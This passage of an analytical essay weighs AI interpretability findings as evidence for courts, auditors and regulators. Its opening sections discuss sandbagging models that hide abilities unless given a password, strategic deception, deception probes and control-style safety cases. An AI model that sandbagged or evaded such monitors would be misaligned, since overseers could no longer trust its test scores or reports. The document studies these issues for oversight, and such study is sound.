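Backup routes can hide a mechanism even from an auditor who tests a model by disabling its parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network that copies its input to two components, A and B, and switches its output on if either component is on. If the input were a racial signal and the output a refusal, disabling either component alone would change nothing, because the other would still carry the signal. The auditor might clear both, although together they account for every refusal. Forcing A on when the signal is absent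 would expose its role, because the model would refuse. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments would expose the backup routes.

Planted behaviours, like the mock crimes in the *Semrau* studies, may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this is because narrow training changes only a small, readable part of a model. Planted sandbagging, however, could be harder to find than natural sandbagging. The red team trained its models to underperform directly, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing, whereas a model that planned its own sandbagging might write down its reasoning. Nobody can correct a published error rate for this bias without knowing its direction.

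Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues go further in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). They argue that researchers cannot yet measure how well any detector finds strategic deception, because they have no examples they can confidently label. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

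A model may mislead people without intending to, as an animal can. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, is acting on a belief about what the opponent will think. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice looks more like the dog. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions in a story. Some prompts seem to change what the model treats as true, in which case its false statement is closer to an honest mistake.

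The paper considers several replies. Researchers could try to detect lies, meaning statements that a model itself treats as false, without asking about the model's purpose. They could take their labels from the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues accept for current models but do not expect to work indefinitely. They could train a model to deceive, but it is just as hard to establish what such a model believes or wants. They could collect cases from real use, or hope that a detector trained on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues consider these approaches valuable but insufficient on their own. The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 is another reason not to rely on the last approach.

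The argument is convincing for strategic deception, and it applies equally to detectors that only question the model. It is much weaker for properties that people can check without looking inside the model. They can check whether an agent deleted the emails, and they can judge whether a chatbot's user was in distress by reading the conversation or asking the user. For those properties, a regulator can ask for an error rate on realistic cases and expect to get one.

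### What internals can contribute to a safety case

A developer that wants to release a powerful model may have to write a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines this kind of assurance case as an assessable argument that shows how risks have been reduced to an appropriate level. The document discusses two ways to make one for a model that might pursue the wrong goals. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm (an inability case) or that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it (a control case).

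An inability case depends on test scores, so it is vulnerable to sandbagging. A probe that finds no deception during the tests would support the scores a little. In the AI Security Institute's game, brief training on correct answers brought out the full ability of every sandbagger, which suggests that such training would support the scores more. However, the red team had trained those models to hide their abilities unless given a password, and that may be easier to undo than a strategy a model had developed itself.

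A probe fits better in a control case, because there it only has to work as an alarm. Suppose a probe catches 57% of false reports and a separate check of the logs catches 80%. If their misses are independent, about 9% of false reports (0.43 × 0.20) get past both. The developer can measure this rate by planting false reports in realistic traffic, but would have to measure it again for each new version of the model.

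A developer might instead want to argue that its model has no harmful goals. This argument would rely most heavily on evidence about the model's internals, and its evidence is the weakest, because it depends on a method finding no harmful goals when no one knows how often the method misses them. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

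Findings from inside a model are more useful for challenging a safety case than for supporting one. A challenger needs only one sound result and doesn't have to show that the method finds everything. If Anthropic had based a safety case for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its perfect honeypot score, the suppression experiment would have been a serious objection, even though it could never have shown that the model was safe.

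## Do pictures of a model's workings persuade more than they prove?

A finding with a known error rate can still mislead people who give it more weight than that rate justifies. Legal scholars have worried about this with brain scans since the 1990s, because a coloured image of a brain can look like a photograph of a thought. A similar worry was one reason the judge in *Semrau* excluded a scan under Rule 403. In the mortgage case, jurors might see an attribution graph with an arrow from a box labelled "race" to one labelled "deny". Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on how people react to brain science, and the results for pictures are less alarming than many lawyers assume.

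### Brain images and brain words

The best-known support for the worry that pictures persuade more than they prove is McCabe and Castel's *Seeing is believing* (2008). In the study, 156 students read three short articles about invented brain studies, each with a mistake in its reasoning. One article claimed that watching television improves maths ability because both involve the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with text alone, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. The articles with brain images got the highest ratings. The effect size was 0.26, or about a quarter of the typical spread in ratings.

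A second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain image with a coloured map of brain activity that looks less like a brain. The effect was 0.20, which would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test. In a third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Those who saw a brain image agreed more strongly that scans can work as lie detectors, with an effect of 0.40.

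The comparison with the bar chart wasn't quite fair. The chart showed only total activity in the temporal lobe, while the image showed that the same spots were active during both tasks. The image was slightly better evidence of a link, so readers had some reason to find it more convincing.

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested words instead of pictures in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They gave people explanations of psychological findings, for example that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation of this was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, and the bad one just restated the finding. Some readers also saw an irrelevant remark that brain scans had traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. This remark made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 people with no training and to 22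 students on a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, set out to build on the image effect but couldn't reproduce it. They ran ten experiments with 1,971 people, using the BBC article, and pooled the results with the original data. They also repeated the wording experiment five times, with about 800 people, and reproduced the wording effect.

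| What the researchers added | Average rise in rating | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Brain image (original result) | 0.26 points out of 4 | 8.7% |
| Brain image (pooled results) | 0.07 points out of 4 | 2.4% |
| Irrelevant neuroscience wording (pooled results) | 0.40 points out of 7 | 6.7% |

The pooled image effect plausibly lies between zero and 0.14 points. The comparison with wording is imperfect, because the wording experiments used only bad explanations and the BBC article already contained plenty of neuroscience without the picture. Michael and colleagues suggest that the text may already have persuaded readers.

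Later work mostly supports a modest effect of words. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, found a mild effect that was stronger for text than for brain images, and stronger for how satisfied people felt than for jury verdicts. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) found that superfluous neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise in an online study of 430 people. In their classroom version, 887 biology and biochemistry students gave the highest ratings to good explanations without superfluous neuroscience.

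The effect probably isn't limited to neuroscience. Väth and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which people preferred explanations in several sciences when they referred to smaller parts or more basic processes. Interpretability findings are explanations of this kind because they explain what a model did by describing its components. If the brain research carries over, lawyers should worry more about the labels on a diagram than about the diagram itself. For example, "feature 4,127 was active" and "the deception feature was active" can describe the same measurement, but the second wording suggests wrongdoing.

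### Mock jurors

*Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (Schweitzer et al., 2011) tested whether brain images influence jurors' decisions. In four experiments, 1,476 people eligible for jury service read written summaries of criminal cases in which the defence argued that a brain defect had prevented the defendant from forming the intent the crime requires. Adding brain images to a neuroscientist's testimony changed neither verdicts nor recommended sentences.

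Aono, Yaffe and Kober (2019), in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, reviewed this and similar studies and concluded that images have no special persuasive power. In one of them, 1,170 people considered an insanity defence, and adding a scan to the expert's testimony made no difference to their verdicts. In another, 73 people saw either scans or a bar chart of the defendant's brain activity, and the two groups reached similar verdicts.

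Their tables leave room for a small effect. In the pooled results of the four experiments, neuroscience testimony with a scan led to fewer guilty verdicts than no neuroscience, while the same testimony without a scan did not. A direct comparison of the two kinds of testimony found no difference, but the scan may have had an effect too small for the experiments to detect. Death-penalty sentencing is a reported exception. *The impact of neuroimages in the sentencing phase of capital trials*, by Saks, Schweitzer and colleagues, studied it with two groups of more than 800 people. According to The Jury Expert, expert evidence helped a defendant diagnosed as a psychopath only when images accompanied it.

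A written description of brain-scan evidence, by contrast, had a large effect in a study by McCabe, Castel and a third researcher. As Jarrett (2011) reports in *Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence*, 330 students read a two-page summary of a murder trial. In one version, a scan had found more activity in frontal brain areas when the defendant denied the killings than when he answered other questions truthfully. Of the students who read this version, 76% considered him guilty, compared with 47% to 53% in the groups that read about a polygraph, a camera that measures skin temperature, or no lie detection.

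The scan evidence deserved much less influence than that if its error rate was close to the one described by an expert witness in Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026). The witness said that brain-scan lie detection had "a huge false positive problem", identifying truthful people as liars 60–70% of the time. At 60%, even a scan that caught every liar would flag liars only about 1.7 times as often as truthful people (1/0.6). A juror who began by thinking guilt and innocence equally likely should end up at most about 63% sure of guilt. The share of jurors who vote to convict could rise by more than a juror's confidence does, because a slight change in belief can tip many undecided people. Still, the students had no reason to trust the scan so much more than the polygraph.

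### People who use AI explanations

Most research on AI explanations has asked whether they help people work with a model. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools for charting a model's workings, one of them SHAP, and surveyed 197 more. The researchers had planted common faults in the data that the charts could have helped expose. Many of the data scientists took the charts at face value, and some thought up reasons why a suspicious pattern made sense. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Compliance officers and jurors are unlikely to do better.

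Trust in a heat map is also a poor guide to its quality. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues divided 166 people among three methods for explaining an image classifier. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods. Grad-CAM improved people's understanding of the classifier most, while Guided Backpropagation scored best on mathematical measures of quality. But Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights. An expert could therefore choose a method with excellent scores on such measures, show the jury a map that mostly traces edges, and be believed as readily as an expert with a better map.

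A more serious problem arises if explanations make people accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and their results were no better than with the advice alone. Similarly, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) found in *HIVE* that people tended to believe visual explanations even when the classifier had misidentified the picture.

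Readable models have a version of the same problem, which matters for the argument that banks should use them. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting it when it badly misjudged an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A juror who glances at a points table may likewise miss its mistakes, though this doesn't undermine the case for letting an expert examine a readable model at length.

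*"How do I fool you?"* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) describes the experiment closest to the mortgage dispute. The researchers built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They produced explanations that closely matched the model's outputs but mentioned only acceptable inputs that correlate with race and gender. Participants who knew the field were much more willing to trust the model after reading one of these explanations than after reading one that disclosed the prohibited inputs. The explanations were written rules, so participants were misled without seeing a picture.

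Explanations can also make people more careful. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations that made the advice easy to check led people to follow wrong advice less often on hard mazes, but made little difference on easy ones, where people could check the advice without them. This fits the other results reasonably well, because a juror can't check a SHAP chart by recomputing it or comparing it with the model.

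An explanation may make people who lose a case less inclined to appeal. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with an AI's help. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

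The researchers attribute most of the rise in trust to people feeling that the court respected them. That is a good reason for courts to explain themselves, but a false explanation delivered politely might have the same effect. The experiment didn't test this, because it only compared giving an explanation with giving no explanation. A bank that sends refused applicants a plausible but unfaithful explanation might face fewer complaints and never have a judge see the explanation.

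The mock jurors in these experiments saw brain scans, and the people who saw attribution maps were judging photographs or checking models. No one deciding a lawsuit saw a circuit diagram or an attribution map, so any claim about how a jury, judge, auditor or regulator would react to a picture of a model's workings is an extrapolation.

A direct test would have to measure how far the picture moves people and how far it ought to. Suppose researchers know from trials that a finding is eight times as likely if the model uses race as if it doesn't. The excess weight that jurors give it is

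$$W=\frac{\text{odds after seeing the finding}\,/\,\text{odds before}}{8}$$

Jurors who start at 20% have odds of 1 to 4. If the finding moves them to 67%, or odds of 2 to 1, their odds have risen eightfold and *W* is 1, meaning they gave the finding the right weight. If it moves them to 90%, or 9 to 1, their odds have risen 36-fold and *W* is 4.5. Researchers could compare *W* for testimony alone, testimony with a graph, and testimony with the same graph under neutral labels. Without such a measure, they can show that a picture persuades people but can't tell whether it persuades them too much.

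### A diagram as an illustrative aid

An American lawyer can show a jury a diagram of a model's workings as evidence or as an illustrative aid. If the lawyer offers it to prove what happened inside the model, it is evidence, so the lawyer must authenticate it and the expert behind it must satisfy Rule 702. An illustrative aid only helps jurors follow the testimony.

Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has governed illustrative aids since December 2024. A judge may allow an aid unless dangers much like those listed in Rule 403 substantially outweigh its usefulness for understanding the evidence or argument. An aid is not evidence, so the judge doesn't consider what it proves. Jurors can't have it during deliberations unless all parties agree or the judge finds good cause. When practicable, it must go into the record so that an appeals court can see it.

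*Admitting AI Art as Demonstrative Evidence* describes how lenient judges were with such displays before the rule existed, when they relied on Rule 611(a), which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. After a Northwest Airlines crash killed 156 people in 1987, the plane's manufacturer showed jurors a six-minute animation of how one of the plane's circuit breakers worked. The airline objected that the animation amounted to the manufacturer's argument. The appeal court agreed but allowed the animation, because an expert could have drawn the same thing while testifying. In *People v. Duenas*, a murder case, California's Supreme Court accepted an animation of the shooting even if details such as the positions of the bullets were wrong, because it illustrated only an expert's opinion.

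Lawyers believe that displays persuade jurors. In the 1940s, the attorney Melvin Belli represented a young woman who had lost a leg in a streetcar accident. At her second trial he handed the jurors an artificial leg to pass around, and they awarded her \$100,000, about 50% more than the first jury had. One pair of trials with different juries proves very little about whether the display raised the award.

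The circuit-breaker film is a weak precedent for an attribution graph. Engineers designed the breaker and knew how it worked, so the film illustrated a mechanism they could describe from other sources. Nobody designed the steps in the graph, which come from the expert's analysis, and the main dispute in the trial may be whether the model really follows them. If a judge allowed the graph as an aid without first examining the method under Rule 702, the jury would see the disputed conclusion after it had passed only the easier test for aids.

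An aid can also convey more than the testimony it illustrates. Suppose the judge admits only the narrower opinion, that the bank's model contains a racial signal that can change decisions. A graph of this application with an arrow from "race" to "deny" would still convey the excluded opinion. The bank's lawyer should ask the judge to compare the picture with what the expert is allowed to say, and to have the expert redraw it if it goes beyond that. A plain bar chart of decisions before and after the intervention would illustrate the permitted testimony just as well.

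The lawyer might try a third route, Rule 1006, which lets a party prove the content of voluminous records with a summary or chart. Unlike an illustrative aid, such a summary is evidence. For example, a table could count refusals by ZIP code across 100,000 applications. A SHAP chart shouldn't qualify, because it also depends on the expert's choice of reference applicants, which isn't in the records.

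### Safeguards

One safeguard is to place a baseline beside the picture, made the same way from a copy of the model with random weights, so that jurors can see whether the two differ. There is only indirect evidence on whether this would help. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found no effect of brain images in four experiments but did find one in a fifth, where people could compare a brain image with other displays of the same kind of data. People seem to notice how a picture looks mainly when they have something to compare it with. A baseline in the same colours and format would at least give them a relevant comparison.

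Letting each side call its own expert, the usual remedy, may not remove the bias that brain images create. Hafdahl (2016), in *Opposing Experts, Relative Judgments, and the Reemergence of the Neuroimage Bias*, tested this with 408 people who read about an assault. When two experts disagreed and only one had a brain image, mock jurors were more punitive if the image belonged to the prosecution and less punitive if it belonged to the defence. In a civil case about chronic pain, with 240 people, mock jurors favoured the claimant if either side had an image, even the defence, and favoured the defence if both sides had only graphs. This was a master's thesis with several small groups, so other researchers need to repeat it. If the criminal result holds, a judge could reduce the problem by making both experts present their findings in the same format.

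Stating error rates and limitations has better support. In the murder-trial study that Jarrett describes, some students read a version in which the expert warned that the scans were unreliable, and they voted guilty about as often as students who hadn't read about a scan. Garrett and Mitchell (2013) found in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* that people gave a match less weight when the examiner admitted that an error was possible, whether the admission came under questioning by the examiner's own side or under cross-examination. But the admission had less effect if the examiner had also described the method. Jurors might likewise give less weight to a 10% false positive rate if an interpretability expert first explains sparse autoencoders at length.

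Warnings don't always work. In the BBC article experiment by McCabe and Castel, half the readers saw a paragraph in which a researcher disputed that scans could catch criminals in the real world. The paragraph made them less happy with the headline but didn't significantly reduce their agreement that scans can detect lies. A number is probably harder to ignore than a general doubt, particularly if the expert states it as a count of cases, such as "of 194 models that this method flags, 99 are harmless".

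Judges can also instruct jurors that a diagram is only an illustration. *Admitting AI Art as Demonstrative Evidence* recounts a Pennsylvania murder trial in which the judge carefully instructed jurors that the prosecution's animation did not recreate the actual event. The state's highest court upheld the animation's use. It is less certain that jurors can follow such instructions. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies of a harder task, in which judges told mock jurors to disregard evidence, and found that the evidence often still influenced verdicts. Jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason. An instruction in the mortgage case should therefore explain that a person or another model chose the label "race", and that the label could be wrong.

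The maze experiments suggest replacing the picture with something that jurors can check. The applicant's expert could run the refused application through the model in front of the jury, suppress the disputed signal and run it again, then do the same with several random signals of equal strength. Jurors would see whether the decision changed when the disputed signal was suppressed and stayed the same when the random ones were. They would still depend on the expert for the claim that the signal represents race.

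Auditors and regulators have no equivalent of Rule 107, and they often read findings in reports that the developer designed, but they can set the format themselves. A regulator could require every diagram to come with a random-model baseline, the method's error rate, and the result of at least one intervention. It could also require the developer to identify features by number in the main text and put the suggested labels in a separate column, next to the evidence for each.

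## Who can produce the evidence, and who can check it?

A regulator can ask for a random-weights baseline beside every diagram, but only someone with access to the model can make one. SHAP requires only running the model many times on different inputs, but most other interpretability methods require access to its internals. An analyst needs the weights to compute gradients or patch a component, and recorded activations to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder. When a developer publishes its weights, anyone with enough computing power can do this work. Otherwise the developer decides who may do it, unless a court or regulator intervenes. If the bank in the mortgage case licensed its model from a vendor, even the bank may lack that access.

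### What the developer has and the challenger lacks

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, reviewed 13 disputes or groups of disputes over automated systems, from DNA software to chatbots. They list seven things that a developer usually has and a challenger usually lacks:

- the model, including its weights and activations or at least the ability to query it;
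- the data used to train and test it;
- documents that record design decisions;
- logs of what the system did in use;
- expertise;
- computing power;
- infrastructure, meaning the tools for running and studying the system.

Cen and colleagues think debates about access neglect the last three. In interpretability, these could matter as much as the weights. If a court ordered a developer to hand over a large language model, the claimant would receive a file too big for an ordinary computer. Her expert might then have to train a sparse autoencoder even though the developer already had one.

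Companies resist disclosure partly by denying that the challenger needs it. They argue that a general description of the method is enough, that their own validation studies have settled the matter, or that a human made the real decision. They also argue that disclosure would cost too much, expose trade secrets or invade users' privacy. Together these arguments can trap a challenger, because a private company controls the proof and can demand a justification for access that no outsider can give without already having the information. The researchers call this the "privatization of proof".

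The study acknowledges that lawyers have long faced opponents who hold all the documents. Its sample began with cases the researchers already knew, so it shows how these disputes unfold but not how common they are.

### A DNA program and a hiring tool

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a criminal defendant in New Jersey sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA mixture points to a particular person. The prosecution relied on published descriptions of the method, 36 validation studies and favourable rulings elsewhere. The appeal court noted that 35 of the 36 studies had been carried out by law enforcement or by Cybergenetics, the program's maker. All the studies predated the version used in the case. Independent experts had inspected a rival program, FST, and found that it silently left out some genetic data, an error that had gone undetected in every validation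 study.

Cybergenetics had offered an inspection at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic liability of \$1 million. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible and ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it.

*Pickett* is unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 disputes over TrueAllele's code, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them, under both *Frye* and *Daubert*. In the three successful cases, the defence could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in similar software. Reviewers could inspect one such program, FST, only because another court had ordered its disclosure. A claimant who wants a model's weights would likewise benefit from an example of an internal examination that revealed something ordinary tests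 had missed. The suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the best available example.

In the second case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's tools for screening job applicants rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. When his lawyers asked for data on whether the tool was biased, Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The lawyers pointed to a Workday fact sheet that described statistical testing for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer.

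Workday had also commissioned internal audits through its lawyers and claimed legal privilege over them. It argued that the privilege covered even the underlying data, because a lawyer had chosen which fields to include, and said it no longer had access to that dataset. The court asked for further argument on this. Workday said the records of who had applied and what happened to them belonged to the employers. The employers referred the plaintiffs' lawyers back to Workday, whose servers held the records.

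If courts accept such answers, companies will have one more reason to avoid bias tests and interpretability audits, or to commission them only through lawyers.

### Replacing one kind of access with another

Cen and colleagues also argue that these disputes could be resolved by substituting one kind of access for another, since different kinds can often serve the same purpose. A company that refuses to release its weights might instead provide test access, logs and computing time. Michigan's state auditor, for example, evaluated an automated system for detecting unemployment fraud by reviewing its outcomes. The auditor examined more than 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and found no actual fraud in 93% of them. A circuit diagram of the system would have added little to that result.

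Substitution works less well when the dispute is about how the model works, such as whether the bank's model used ZIP code as a stand-in for race. Access to a model without its data can also be useless. In a lawsuit by Houston teachers, an expert saw part of the code that scored them but could not reproduce any score, because each one depended on other teachers' data.

The study proposes a three-step test for judges. The first step ends the request if the claimant can already prove her case, or could not prove it even with all the company's access. The second compares the access she wants with the minimum she would need to reproduce the basis of her claim:

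$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{benefit of minimum access}}{\text{risk of minimum access}}$$

The benefit is what it would cost the claimant to get equivalent access herself, and the risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the ability to run test applications is worth \$100,000 to the mortgage applicant and exposes the bank to an expected loss of \$20,000, so the ratio of benefit to risk is 5. If access to the weights is worth \$600,000 to her but carries a 30% risk of a leak that would cost the bank \$1 million, the ratio is 2 and the request for the weights fails. If that request had passed, the bank could still have offered a less risky alternative under the third step, provided it served her purpose equally well.

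Cen and colleagues expect most requests for weights to fail the second step. The first could be even harder to pass, because the bank could argue that interpretability is too unreliable for the weights to help her. She would do better to ask for a specific experiment, such as suppressing a suspected racial signal and rerunning her application. The formula is also flawed, because the cost of replicating a model is a poor measure of its value as evidence.

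### Ways to open a model, and the trade-secret objection

In American civil cases, the parties obtain evidence from each other before trial through discovery. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires discovery requests to be relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. It also normally requires testifying experts to disclose the facts and data they considered in forming their opinions, so a bank that calls an interpretability expert has to reveal at least part of the analysis.

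A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy may cite *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report in which COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him high-risk on all three scales. Loomis argued that due process entitled him to know how the tool weighted its factors, which its maker, Northpointe, kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because he could check the information behind his scores and dispute the scores themselves, and because studies from other states had found the tool reasonably accurate. But it required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy and the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin.

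*Loomis* set a constitutional minimum for sentencing, so it does not decide what a claimant can obtain through civil discovery. Baker and Hobart are sceptical of claims that a company cannot show its weights even to a judge, because courts can issue protective orders and already handle classified information. They think a party that wants to use an AI output should either disclose material information about it or lose the right to use it. That rule would not help the mortgage applicant much, because the bank can defend itself without offering evidence from inside its model.

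COMPAS later came before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), with a different result. People serving life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles challenged the parole board's use of the tool. The court ordered Northpointe, which was not a party, to produce its statistical models and the data behind them, but only to named lawyers and approved experts. Northpointe then tried to keep the material from the prisoners' expert, Cynthia Rudin, who had said that someone should put the company out of business, and argued that her access would threaten its "very existence". The judge let her see the material because she had never worked for a competitor and would be bound by the protective order.

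Evidence can be harder to get from developers who are not parties to a lawsuit. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reports that a judge refused to compel OpenAI and Anthropic to provide evidence for three cases against Meta.

A leaked copy of a frontier model could do far more damage than a leaked COMPAS formula, so a judge might prefer inspection in a secure setting. *The New York Times* had trouble with this arrangement when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on two virtual machines. After the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and search results disappeared from one machine. The newspaper blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the set-up. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and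 file names that made it usable.

Hollywood studios got better terms from the image generator Midjourney. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), Midjourney must copy the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The order covers data, and a judge might well hesitate to order the same for model weights. A compromise would be to keep the weights on a third party's servers and forbid the developer from watching the other side's experiments.

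A federal judge can also appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert could examine the weights without giving them to either side, and both sides could question the expert. This would protect secrets well, but the court would get only one analysis, and Mahale's study suggests that a competent analyst could defend thousands of different ones. Each side should therefore be able to request additional analyses.

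### Keeping the model as it was

Access is of little use if the model that made the decision no longer exists. To let someone else check a finding, a company or expert needs to keep several records:

| What to keep | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact weights, with a checksum (a short code that reveals any change to the file) | To confirm that this model made the decision |
| The full input, including hidden instructions and anything that outside tools returned | To rerun the same case |
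| Settings such as the random seed and numerical precision | To tell a real difference from a chance variation |
| The analysis code, reference applicants, thresholds and any trained probe or autoencoder | To repeat the analysis and try other choices |
| A log of every analysis, including discarded ones | To see whether someone selected the result |

The Justice Department's December memo gives companies another reason to keep such records. In the EU, a court can presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.

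Developers update and retire models much faster than courts decide cases. Suppose the bank refuses the applicant in January, replaces its model in March and receives her complaint in October. In the United States, parties must preserve evidence once they can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If the bank deletes the old weights in March as part of a routine update, with no sign of a dispute, it probably breaches no duty to her. If it deletes them in November, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the judge to order measures to repair the harm to her case. The judge must find that the bank intended to deprive her of the evidence before telling jurors to presume it was unfavourable to the bank.

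Without the old weights, her expert could still analyse past decisions if the bank kept records of them. The expert could also test the new model, but would have to show that the relevant part had not changed. This is especially difficult for findings about a model's internals, because retraining can change what a component or direction represents, and a probe built for one version may fail on the next.

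Even records of a system's outputs can disappear. Nearly a year after suing, *The New York Times* learned that OpenAI had not been preserving the logs of ChatGPT's answers that the newspaper wanted as evidence. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), immigration officials had been deleting the spreadsheets their software produced every day. The judge remarked that this might not be best practice but ordered no change. A claimant who expects to need a model's internals should therefore ask immediately for the model to be preserved, before asking for access to it.

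### Choosing which results to show

Good records also make it harder to hide unfavourable results. A party can run many analyses and present only the one it likes. In Mahale's study, 28.5% of the analyses placed the behaviour in a few components in the late layers. If a party wanted that result and hired five consultants who chose their settings independently, there would be about an 81% chance that at least one would reach it (1 − 0.715<sup>5</sup>). The party could call that consultant as its expert, and the federal rules would generally prevent the other side from obtaining the others' opinions.

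The consultant who testifies might be honest and know nothing about the other four, so cross-examination would reveal little unless the judge had ordered both sides to disclose every analysis they commissioned. Privilege can make such disclosure harder to obtain, as in the Workday case. However, a party that deliberately discloses a favourable privileged audit in a federal case may have to disclose others on the same subject if fairness requires the court to consider them together. Regulators can avoid much of this problem by accepting the finding only if it comes with a complete log.

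Researchers have shown that a developer can make explanations of a harmful model look harmless. An opposing expert therefore needs to examine the model as well as the developer's explanation of it.

### Letting the other side choose the tests

In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) propose giving more control to the party that wants to find faults. They discuss criminal cases in which prosecutors use software to match DNA or identify gunshots. They argue that reading the source code can reveal programming mistakes but not how often the program is wrong. Developers' validation studies measure errors, but the test cases may be easier than the defendant's.

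Under their proposal, the defence chooses a family *F* of test sets that resemble the case, and a measure of acceptable performance. The program *A* passes only if

$$\text{check}(A,Q)=\text{Pass}\quad\text{for every test set }Q\text{ in }F$$

For a mixture of two people's DNA that contains very little material, one test set might match the mixture in the number of people, another in the amount of DNA, and a third in the laboratory equipment used. The program would have to pass on each set, whatever its average across them. A test set too small for a confident answer also counts as a failure, so those who rely on the program have to find enough data.

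The mortgage applicant could use the same approach without seeing the bank's model weights. She might choose test applications from her neighbourhood, or from people with short credit histories, and compare refusal rates by race. The approach would also be a good way to test an interpretability method. If the bank offered as evidence a probe that found no sign of its model using race, she could choose mortgage models known to use race through surnames or ZIP codes, and measure how often the same kind of probe failed to detect this.

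A challenger can also select results unfairly. If a sound program has a 5% chance of failing each test by chance alone, it will fail at least one of 20 independent tests about 64% of the time. Abebe and colleagues expect the check to allow for statistical uncertainty, and relevance rules would exclude tests unrelated to the case. They admit that their framework does not settle what happens when the prosecution objects to the defence's choices. A judge could reduce the problem by having both sides agree on the tests before anyone sees the results.

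The proposal also depends on people who can run the tests. The experts who know a product best often work for its vendor, and some vendors refuse research licences to independent scientists while telling courts that their software has passed peer review. Abebe and colleagues want governments to pay for technical staff in public defenders' offices, as New York's Legal Aid Society has done with its Digital Forensics Unit. The mortgage applicant's case is civil, so she would have no public defender and would need either a lawyer willing to pay an expert in advance or a researcher willing to work for free.
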